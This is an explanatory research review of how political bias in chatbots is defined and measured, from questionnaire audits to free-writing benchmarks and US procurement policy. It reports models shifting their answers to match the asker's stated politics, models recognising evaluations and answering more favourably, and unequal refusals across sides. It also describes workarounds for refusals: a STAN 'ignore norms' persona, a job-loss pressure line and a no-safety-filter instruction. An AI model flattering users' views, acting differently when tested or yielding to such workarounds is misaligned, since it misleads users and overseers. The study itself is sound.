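# Research directions for measuring and reducing political bias in language models

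## What political bias in a language model means, and what researchers disagree about

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are language models with a chat interface. People ask them about policies and the news, and some American voters used one to work through their ballots in 2026, according to an opinion column in The New Republic. Political bias in a language model is a systematic tendency to favour one political side, in the positions the model states or in how it treats requests. Most published tests of mainstream chatbots find a lean to the left. Researchers disagree about the size of this lean, its causes, and whether the tests measure it at all.

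### How a chatbot comes to produce political text

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nobody marks its answers about taxation right or wrong at this stage, but the text contains more of some opinions than of others, and the model's predictions reflect those proportions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a think tank's test of seven chatbots in late 2025, attributes the left lean of mainstream models partly to the weight of Reddit and Wikipedia in their training data. That is plausible, but the Brookings team tested finished products and not training data, so the explanation remains a guess.

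After this stage, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer shows it examples of good answers, asks people to rate competing answers, and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Raters who find one side's arguments more reasonable will pass that preference on to the model without meaning to. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some developers give their models a political leaning deliberately. Arya, the chatbot of the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question Brookings put to it.

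The system prompt comes next. It is a set of standing instructions from the developer that the model receives before the user's first message. Users usually don't see it, and the developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. The New Republic lists several edits to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. One added an instruction not to name Musk as a top spreader of misinformation. Another, in July 2025, encouraged political incorrectness, and Grok then called itself "MechaHitler".

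Developers of products that search the web can also influence the political leaning of the answers by choosing the sources, though this does not always work. In the Brookings test, Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited a handful of conservative outlets but still scored left of centre on both quizzes.

The last factor is chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Suppose a model would answer "agree" to some statement 60% of the time and "disagree" 40% of the time. A researcher who asks once has a 40% chance of recording the less typical answer. Asking three times and keeping the majority answer, roughly what Brookings did, only lowers that chance to about 35%, and it hides the split between answers. Arya's answers differed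 between tries on 42.5% of the 80 questions.

### Five things that go by the name of bias

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for a 600-word essay in favour of a carbon tax, and another asks for one against it. A carbon tax is a charge on fuels in proportion to the carbon dioxide they release.

Suppose a chatbot writes an excellent essay supporting a tax for one user and an equally long and persuasive essay opposing it for another. A third user then asks whether it supports the tax, and it says that it does. A questionnaire would detect this *stated position*, but the first two users still received equally good essays.

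Now suppose the chatbot declines to give its own view, but the opponent's essay is 300 words long, hedged throughout, and ends with a paragraph of counter-arguments that the supporter's essay lacks. This is *unequal help*. The opposite is even-handedness, which means giving equally good help with matched requests from opposing sides.

A study that scores only completed essays will miss *unequal refusal*. Suppose the chatbot always writes the supporter's essay but refuses the opponent in three tries out of ten, on the ground that the text might mislead people. If the seven essays it does write are as good as the supporter's, the study would find no difference between the two sides.

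*One-sided framing* is easiest to see when the user hasn't asked for a side. If a user asks what a carbon tax is, a chatbot might call it a way to make polluters pay and never mention heating bills, or do the reverse. Every sentence in the answer can be true, because the slant comes from word choice and omission. Readers with different politics are therefore likely to disagree about whether the answer is slanted.

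A chatbot could do well on all of this and still give twice the true figure for the tax's yearly cost to a household in both essays. One wrong number is only a mistake, but *factual error that favours a side* becomes political bias when the errors repeatedly favour the same side across many topics. Here, at least, a researcher can check the answer against a record, although someone still has to choose which facts to check.

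Two studies of the same chatbot can reach opposite conclusions and both be right if they measure different things. In the Brookings test, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer the quiz questions, so there were few stated positions to score. Those refusals don't show whether essays written by either model would be biased. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own working definition of bias, tied to a test the company built, and Brookings knew of no industry-wide benchmark.

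The five can also conflict. If the arguments commonly made for one side contain more false claims, a chatbot that corrects falsehoods will correct that side more often, and counting corrections will make it seem to help the two sides unequally. Some people argue that an accurate model is bound to look left-leaning.

### Why full neutrality may be out of reach

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system could be politically neutral, even in principle. They say any answer takes some position, because the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Views midway between left and right are still political, and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody could confirm a system was neutral, because its effects are too uncertain to trace and its makers' intentions can't be inspected. They also identify practical obstacles, including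 biased data, biased raters, and random sampling, which means that a model that is neutral on average can still give a one-sided answer.

The argument about sampling is weak if bias means a systematic tendency, because random variation around a neutral average isn't systematic. The difficulty of verifying effects and intentions doesn't affect a comparison of two carbon-tax essays, which requires knowing neither. The argument about standards does hold, because someone has to decide whether the two requests are a fair match and whether the two essays are equally good, and no one can decide that from a position outside politics.

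It doesn't follow that all answers are equally biased, and Fisher and colleagues don't claim it does. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways of approximating it, at the level of the single output, the whole system, or the "ecosystem" of all systems on the market. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from the university's AI institute, sets out the same scheme for policymakers. Applied to the question "Should we have a carbon tax?", it looks like this:

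| Level | Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Frustrates users; biased if only one side's questions trigger it |
| Output | Avoidance | The model explains how such a tax works and stops there | A bare fact can read as an endorsement |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all the reasonable views | Someone must define "reasonable"; weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
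| Output | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as partial | The label doesn't cancel the influence |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Every user gets much the same answer | No tailoring to the user |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Each user gets an answer that mirrors their own leaning | Reinforces what people already believe |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | The leanings remain |
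| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Chatbots with different leanings compete | Works only if users know which leans where |

Some of these definitions exclude each other, so a developer can't satisfy them all. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the model M should respond to a question x in about the same way whether the accompanying information about the user is K or L. Reflective neutrality requires the response to change with the user, which many other researchers would call accommodation, or sycophancy, and count as a fault. A finding that a chatbot "adapts to the user's politics" is therefore a success or a failure depending on which definition in the table the reader uses.

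The formula for diversity also has a gap, because it requires only that the variance of answers across models exceed some threshold. Variance measures how spread out the answers are, regardless of where their centre lies, so a market in which every chatbot leaned left, some slightly and some heavily, could pass. Fisher and colleagues can't want that, since they complain that most current models share a liberal bias.

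They also tested the scheme on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, which newer releases have since replaced. On 150 political opinion questions, each asked in 20 wordings, GPT-4o laid out several viewpoints 99.3% of the time. R1 took a side without flagging it in about 21% of answers, and Llama did so in 8%. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and its labels matched human judgement only 75% of the time in a small check, so the ranking is better treated as a demonstration of the scheme than as a finding about the models.

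### How the US government defines the matter

American officials have recently written their own definitions, which carry financial consequences and legal liability. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion as the named example. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet that transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

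The order cites three incidents, each showing a different kind of bias. An image generator made factual errors by changing the race or sex of historical figures. Another refused requests unequally, declining to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but making them for other groups. A chatbot stated a position, answering that misgendering is wrong even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

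Agencies are applying the order. In December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules and suggested that they might ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. It lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The policy scholar Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's letter to its contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), put the two principles into a contract clause and made non-compliance a possible ground for terminating the contract.

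A stricter version may follow. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, published a draft clause in June 2026. According to the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the clause would let the government test a contractor's model unannounced, against benchmarks it need not reveal beforehand. The privacy group EPIC and its allies object that nobody has defined the neutrality these benchmarks would measure, which leaves much to the discretion of whoever is in office.

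In its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, proposes to apply the existing ban on deceptive business practices to AI companies across the market. The FTC argues in its announcement that consumers expect objectivity and accuracy, so a company that distorts answers to serve undisclosed ideological objectives may be deceiving them. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the draft allows for the fact that AI systems legitimately balance several goals and that users may ask for inaccurate text, for instance in fiction. Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and a month later the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal.

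Both texts concern deliberate steering and give weight to disclosure. Researchers mostly measure whether a model's answers lean politically, regardless of who caused the lean or whether anyone disclosed it. A chatbot that accidentally picked up a strong lean from its training data could fail every academic test and arguably still fall outside the FTC's theory. A developer that openly advertised its chatbot as conservative would seem to face little risk under that theory.

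### What the evidence has to decide

The most basic dispute is whether a measured political lean reflects the model or the test. Brookings found that Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire, compared with earlier results, but its answers to a Pew Research Center quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". Grok may have no stable political position, or one of the quizzes may lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its makers say it measures, at least when a machine takes it.

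Fisher and colleagues want developers to publish a separate bias label for each country and language because they think bias often differs between regions. If a model leans one way in English and another in Polish, a single score does not describe its bias in either language.

A chatbot's political lean can also change between versions. In an analysis cited by Brookings, the New York Times asked the May and July 2025 versions of Grok the same questions and found that more than half the answers had moved to the right. Brookings found no such shift in the other mainstream chatbots. It found that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered quiz questions that its successor, Sonnet 4.5, mostly refused, which is a large change in behaviour but not clearly a change in political lean.

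Political bias in a model may or may not affect its users. Stanford HAI cites research in which AI-generated messages shifted people's attitudes on gun control and climate action. But a message written to persuade is very different from an ordinary chat about a ballot, and an opinion measured immediately afterwards may not last until polling day.

Finally, developers want to know whether they can reduce bias without making the model worse. Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for plain answers to questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It offered a range of viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Many people would not consider such very cautious answers about basic rights neutral.

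## Questionnaire studies, and how answers change with who seems to be asking

Most of the early evidence for a left lean comes from questionnaires written for people. They take little effort to run and give one score per model, which makes models easy to compare. But the score also depends on how the researcher words the question and, according to experiments from 2026, on what the prompt implies about the person asking.

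### How a model takes the test

The Political Compass Test consists of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each statement, the respondent chooses strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The test's website converts the choices into two coordinates between −10 and +10, an economic one running from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

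To give this test to a model, a researcher typically sends each statement with the four options and an instruction to reply with one of them. A script then scores the replies. Because a single reply depends partly on chance, researchers who run a model on their own hardware sometimes read the probability it assigns to each option instead. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) scored models this way in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. A model that assigns 0.6 to "agree" and 0.4 to "disagree" gets 60% of the score for "agree" plus 40% of the score for "disagree".

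The Political Compass website keeps its scoring weights secret. Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random answer sheets and worked out the weights from the coordinates it returned. They found that 18 statements affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and one affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social statement moves the social coordinate by 0.47. So a claim based on this test that a model is economically left-wing rests on 18 statements, which have barely changed since 2001.

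Pew Research Center survey data show how Democrats and Republicans answered each question, so a researcher can check which party's supporters a model's answers resemble without deciding in advance which option is left-wing.

### Early results, and why they were fragile

The first studies appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. In January 2023, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte placed ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quadrant of the political compass. Later that year, Santurkar and colleagues found that leading models' answers were closer to those of educated, liberal Americans than to those of the general public. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024), Peng, Yang and colleagues put questions from Pew and the American National Election Studies to 43 models from American, European, Chinese and Middle Eastern developers, released between April 2023 and September 2024. Most of the models came out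 left or centre-left.

Many models decline such questions, but researchers have found ways around this. Peng and colleagues had a fallback prompt that told the model to play STAN ("Strive To Avoid Norms"), a character who ignores the usual rules. It's debatable whose opinion the answer then represents.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how forcing language models to choose an answer affects their responses. They found 12 earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass Test, ten of which had used prompts meant to force a choice. They then tested ten models without forcing a choice. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four GPT models gave no usable answers. The most compliant model, an early Mistral 7B, gave usable answers 75.8% of the time. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt made GPT-3.5 answer, made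 the Llama 2 models stop answering, and had almost no effect on GPT-4. If a model takes a side only under pressure, its answer is weak evidence of what it would tell an ordinary user.

Rewording the question also changed the answers. When Röttger and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a larger shift than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements.

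When prompted for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance, GPT-3.5 reversed its usual answer on 19 statements and Mistral 7B on 23. Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement. This looks more like a tendency to agree when the prompt lists options than a change of politics. Survey researchers call the similar tendency in people acquiescence.

The left lean remains, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten multiple-choice wordings. But the experiments cast doubt on the score's precision and on any ranking of models that differ by only a point or two.

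### Measuring the distance to each party

Suppose a survey question has four ordered options, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose". The invented figures below give the share of answers for each option.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Democrats | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Republicans | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one row into another, where moving a share of 0.1 by one option takes 0.1 units of work. It is easiest to calculate with running totals. After options 1, 2 and 3, the model's totals are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and the Democrats' are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to a distance of 0.4. The Republicans' totals are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so their gaps from the model's are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to a distance of 1.6.

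The largest possible distance with four options is 3, which occurs when everyone in one group chooses option 1 and everyone in the other chooses option 4. Dividing by 3 gives normalised distances of about 0.13 to Democrats and 0.53 to Republicans, so this model answers much more like a Democrat. For n options, the formula is W = Σ|Pₖ − Qₖ| / (n − 1), where Pₖ and Qₖ are the running totals up to option k and the sum runs over the first n − 1 options.

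### What happens when the asker names a party

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) kept the questions fixed and changed only the asker. In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30,990 responses. In the first round, the asker gave no introduction, and each model answered the Political Compass Test, 25 items from Pew's political typology quiz and about 1,550 Pew survey questions. All six models leaned left on all three sets of questions.

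The second round used the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, along with the other two tests. This time, some conditions began with a sentence about the asker.

| Asker | Text before the question | Survey items on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | None | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Introduces the asker as an AI audit researcher | Within 5 points of the above |
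| Progressive | "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question." | 85–93% |
| Conservative | "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share of items on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats by between 28 and 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On the Political Compass Test, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 to +2, it moved GPT-5 from −1.07 to +0.47. Five of the six models ended up right of centre, while GPT-4o moved from −1.12 to −0.50. Naming a think tank (the Heritage Foundation or the Center for American Progress) produced the same pattern, but weaker.

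On average, the progressive sentence brought the answers 0.010 closer to Democrats in normalised Wasserstein distance, while the conservative one brought them 0.081 closer to Republicans, about eight times as much. All six models showed this asymmetry.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models already assume a left-leaning asker when a questionnaire has no introduction, so announcing one changes little. To check this, they took the 30 most partisan questions and asked each model which option the asker wanted to hear, before it gave its own answer. The models named the option Democrats prefer 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% when the asker was introduced as progressive, and 19% when the asker was introduced as conservative. When the models were asked to describe the likely asker, 94% of the 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and 91% cited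 the multiple-choice format as the clue. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that political bias audits partly measure how models accommodate an imagined researcher, though they don't claim the left lean would disappear without one.

### Does the asymmetry point to an imagined progressive?

The experiment clearly shows that a dozen words about the asker can move a model's score across the political centre. The evidence is much weaker for the further claim that the default score already reflects the model adjusting its answers to suit a progressive asker.

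A ceiling effect could produce most of the asymmetry. A model that is closer to Democrats on 74% of items has 26 points of room to move left and 74 to move right. A rise of 13 points, typical of the progressive cue, uses half the room on the left. A fall of 45 points, typical of the conservative cue, uses about three fifths of the room on the right, so the two cues have similar effects relative to the room available.

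The Wasserstein distance also limits how closely a model can match a group, because Törnberg and Schimmel's main run recorded one answer per question, and a single answer can never match a group of people who disagree. On the invented question above, a model that always picks option 2 is 0.27 from the Democrats. Moving one step right, to option 3, brings it 0.13 closer to the Republicans, but moving one step left, to option 1, brings it no closer to the Democrats.

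The eightfold figure is also unstable. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs of the survey questions, the leftward shift fell from 0.010 to about zero, while the rightward shift hardly changed. Dividing by a number that small can give almost any ratio. The rightward shift was larger in every rerun, so it is fair to call it "much larger" but not "eight times" larger.

Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling effect fits their data, and use it to argue against the idea that models resist conservative cues. But a ceiling effect also means the data can be explained without assuming that the model imagines a progressive asker. A model with its own left lean would show the same asymmetry if it shifted its answers partway towards the views of anyone who named a party.

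Studies in which answers have room to move in either direction find more balanced shifts. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, scored answers about abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 when given no information about the user. Its average rose by 1.6 points to 8.40 with strongly liberal users and fell by 2.0 points to 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had models comment on invented news items for users with different political profiles. On a scale from −10 to +10, the two models whose answers changed most, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, moved by as much as 9 points to the right and 7 to the left.

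A similar asymmetry appears when the prompt assigns the model a role instead of describing the asker. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave seven open models 200,000 invented personas to adopt while taking the Political Compass Test. Adding a right-authoritarian label to the persona moved every model in the intended direction. Left-libertarian labels had mixed effects, and moved three of the four smallest models in the wrong direction on the economic axis.

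Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest left at baseline shifted furthest right under the conservative cue (r = 0.80), which they read as a sign of accommodation. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the shift is the baseline lean minus the lean under the cue. If the two leans were unrelated and varied equally between models, the baseline would still correlate with the shift at 1/√2, or about 0.71. The arithmetic part is smaller if models differ more under the cue than at baseline. They do on the item shares (14–43% under the cue against 70–77% at baseline), where it would be nearer 0.2. The larger problem is that with only six models, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98.

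Even a real correlation wouldn't settle the matter, because a model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. If every model did so, they would all give roughly the same answers, and the models that started furthest left would shift the most. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that ideologically committed models should resist such an instruction, but models routinely follow role-play instructions.

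The direct evidence about the default asker is mixed. A model that names the Democratic option as the one the asker wants to hear may just be naming the answer it rates best. When Törnberg and Schimmel had models place the default asker on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly in the middle.

They also introduced the asker as a student, an ordinary American or a retiree. If the lean came mostly from tailoring answers to a presumed academic, introducing a retiree should have removed much of it. The average distance from Democrats rose by only 0.03 for the retiree and 0.04 for the ordinary American, against 0.47 for the conservative Republican. But GPT-5's distance nearly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.32, when the asker was an ordinary American. Tailoring answers to a presumed researcher therefore seems to explain a modest part of the default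 lean for most of these models, and possibly a large part for GPT-5. This is uncertain, because two of the three introductions mentioned a survey.

### How much the rest of the set-up matters

Debevc and colleagues measured how much the way a test is given changes the score, separately from the effect of any stated asker. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Testing every combination of language, phrasing, answer format and other factors would have taken too long, so they sampled 300 combinations per condition, chosen to cover each factor's options evenly. They did this at three levels of compression, which means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory.

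They then divided the variation in each coordinate into two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Here C is the coordinate and s is one set-up. The first term is the model's indecision, or how widely its probabilities spread over the four answers when the prompt stays the same. The second is prompt sensitivity, or how far the average answer moves between set-ups. Debevc and colleagues split the second term further by factor.

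Language was among the largest influences, often shifting the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. Multilingual audits examine whether these shifts reflect politics or translation. The phrasing of the instruction, the answer format and the order of the options also had measurable effects. Compression had the smallest effect. All these shifts are much smaller than those Röttger and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5, but Debevc and colleagues report typical shifts, while the GPT-3.5 figure compares two contrasting wordings.

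Assigned identities had far larger effects. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 by default, +6.94 when told to play a free-market libertarian and −7.42 when told to play a Marxist. One version of the prompt also told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", which moved them between 0.59 and 3.12 points towards the authoritarian end when they wrote out an answer before choosing an option.

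The study also shows why a score near the centre can mislead. Random answers average out to (0, 0), and the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to that point. Its individual answers were split about evenly between left and right, and between libertarian and authoritarian. In the largest Gemma model, about 70% of answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction. A researcher who looked only at the coordinates might call the small model more neutral, when it was hardly responding to the content of the statements.

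All eight models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the split between factors may not hold for those. The method should still work, at least on models whose answer probabilities researchers can read.

### Models that recognise a test

People often present themselves favourably when they know they are being assessed, and models do something similar. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that models gave more socially desirable answers to a personality questionnaire, and attributes this to the models implicitly recognising the test. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), AI characters responding to a series of scenarios often remarked that they were being evaluated. One, written to be sceptical, called it a "lightning round". Each character went through the series only once, in a single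 long conversation, so these remarks illustrate the behaviour but don't measure how often it occurs.

There is less evidence on political questions. Debevc and colleagues found that reminding models that they were taking a political test moved their answers slightly towards the centre in most runs. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, introducing the asker as an audit researcher changed almost nothing. That could mean that recognising a test doesn't affect the answers, or that the models had already recognised it from the multiple-choice format. To find out which, researchers would need to ask the same political question in a form that doesn't look like a test.

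### A design that would separate lean from accommodation

Timoneda's experiment comes closest. It consisted of 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. The user greeted the system, explained why a topic was on their mind, and revealed a political view over several turns of small talk. The user then asked a plain question with no lettered options, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and followed it with two requests for a direct answer.

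Timoneda also counted refusals as results, and classed answers that set out both sides without choosing as refusals. This was essential on abortion, because five of the six systems refused at least 76% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 refused strongly conservative users less often, taking a position in 35% of its answers to them and about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

This design doesn't vary the wording of the question. A fuller version would cross each type of asker with perhaps ten wordings, some of them reversed so that agreement means the opposite. Timoneda ran 50 conversations with the same wording for each combination of system, topic and user, so running five conversations with each of ten wordings would keep the total the same. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) offers a partial template, since it tests contested terms, loaded premises and user biographies within one framework.

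Studies should separately test the effects of askers revealing their politics through an identity and through a stated opinion. Fu and colleagues found that the more a model was affected by one signal, the less it tended to be affected by the other, with a correlation of −0.76 across 13 models. Kimi K2.5 moved towards the presumed politics of a user's group but away from opinions the user stated. Studies should also include askers who give as much personal detail as the others but no political signal. Audits of real user accounts could then check whether the results hold outside scripted conversations.

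Let L be a model's average answer to left-wing askers and R its average answer to right-wing ones. The midpoint, (L + R)/2, estimates the model's own lean, and half the gap, (L − R)/2, estimates how far it accommodates the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel's figures give a rough idea of what these estimates might look like. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closer to Democrats on 85–93% of items with the progressive asker and on 14–15% with the conservative one. Their midpoints therefore lie between about 50% and 54%, and their answers appear to mostly reflect the asker's politics. The model that moved least was closer to Democrats on 43% of items with the conservative asker, which puts its midpoint between 64% and 68%.

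With no asker stated, though, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closer to Democrats on at least 70% of items, well to the left of their own midpoints. Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this gap to the models answering as if a progressive researcher were asking. If the gap closes when an apolitical user raises the same issues in ordinary conversation, their explanation is right. If it stays, these models lean left by default and drop the lean only in response to cues from the user.

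## Tests that ask models to write freely

People usually ask chatbots to explain, argue or write something, not to answer multiple-choice questions, and the political views a model expresses can differ between the two formats. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B reversed about a third of their multiple-choice answers when they wrote free text. Many researchers have therefore turned to open-ended generation, in which they score texts the model writes. These tests can detect unequal help and one-sided framing, which questionnaires miss. But researchers need to score thousands of texts, and they now usually use another language model to do it.

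### Building a test, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot treats supporters and opponents of a carbon tax alike. She collects requests like those real users send, such as requests for a speech, a blog post or a letter to a newspaper. She writes each one in two matched versions, one for the tax and one against it, and perhaps adds a neutral version that only names the topic. She sends every version several times and in several wordings, and scores the answers.

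A researcher could label the stance of each text and count the labels. This method is simple, but a weak essay for a tax and an excellent one against it would both count as doing what the user asked. Comparing the two essays side by side would reveal the difference, but it requires a judgement about quality.

### IssueBench

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) takes its prompts from real conversations. The team started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots, and filtered out non-English messages and obviously irrelevant topics such as coding. They then used GPT-4 to pick out 32,100 messages about political issues. Its choices matched human labels for 94.7% of a sample of 1,000 messages. The team used software to group similar messages, discarded spam and very toxic groups, and named one issue for each of the 212 groups that remained.

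About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the topic of each with a blank and deleted any words that took a side. For example, a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about [blank], with the misspelling kept. This produced 3,916 different templates. Each of the 212 issues has a neutral, a positive and a negative version ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"). Combining these with the templates gives 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

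In November 2024 the team ran a sample of 1,000 templates on GPT-4o-mini and seven open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 families, collecting five answers to each prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, which was also one of the models tested, gave each answer one of six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral, mostly con, only con, or refusal. To check its labels, two of the researchers labelled 500 answers by hand, disagreeing on 14. The classifier had a macro F1 of 0.77 against the hand labels, out of a maximum of 1. This score falls when a classifier misses answers that belong under a label or includes ones that don't. Most errors confused "only" with "mostly", and merging the two raised the score to 0.88.

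Röttger and colleagues say a model has a default stance on an issue if at least half its answers to the neutral version get the same label. Every model had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 and took a side on 111 of those. Most people would want some of these stances, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. GPT-4o-mini stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and of reducing carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

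The wording of the issues may explain part of this contrast. Unlike "the ethics of abortion", which is a question, "the reduction of carbon emissions" is a goal that one side pursues, and a text about a goal tends to explain why people want it. Repeating the test with "the ethics of gender-inclusive language" would show how much the wording matters.

GPT-4o-mini usually took the side the prompt asked for, doing so on 167 issues for the positive version and 197 for the negative. But it often hedged. For the positive version, most of its answers on 77 issues favoured the issue but also mentioned points against it. The more often its answers to neutral prompts on an issue were wholly favourable, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text on request (r = −0.65). A user who disagrees with the model's default view is therefore more likely to get a qualified essay than a user who shares it.

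The eight models had nearly the same stances, except on Chinese politics, where Qwen was more favourable to China's political system than the rest. For 20 issues, the team could compare the models with American voters who had answered yes-or-no questions on the website iSideWith. They scored each issue from −1 to +1 by subtracting the share against it from the share in favour. On average, the models' scores were about 0.3 away from Democrats' scores and about 0.8 away from Republicans'.

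This comparison is good evidence of which way the models lean, but not of how extreme they are. On the death penalty, Democrats scored −0.04 and the models about −0.5, which Röttger and colleagues describe as more extreme. But the voters' score reflects how many people hold a view, while a model's score reflects how often it writes in one direction. A model whose essays all leaned mildly towards a policy would score +1 and appear more extreme than either party.

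### The Swedish election of 2026

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Sweden's parliamentary election of 13 September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three popular online voter guides, added ten of their own, and combined them with 77 IssueBench templates translated into Swedish. With three framings, this made 24,717 prompts per model. Between 30 July and 12 August, they sent the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2512, Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest. Of the 148,302 attempts, 146,350 produced a usable text.

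Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the texts, and the team converted the labels into a score from −2 (against the proposal) to +2 (for it). The voter guides place each party on the same scale. All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but the differences were tiny and none was statistically significant. Grok was practically tied between the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the centre-right party of the prime minister. It also differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender:

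| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

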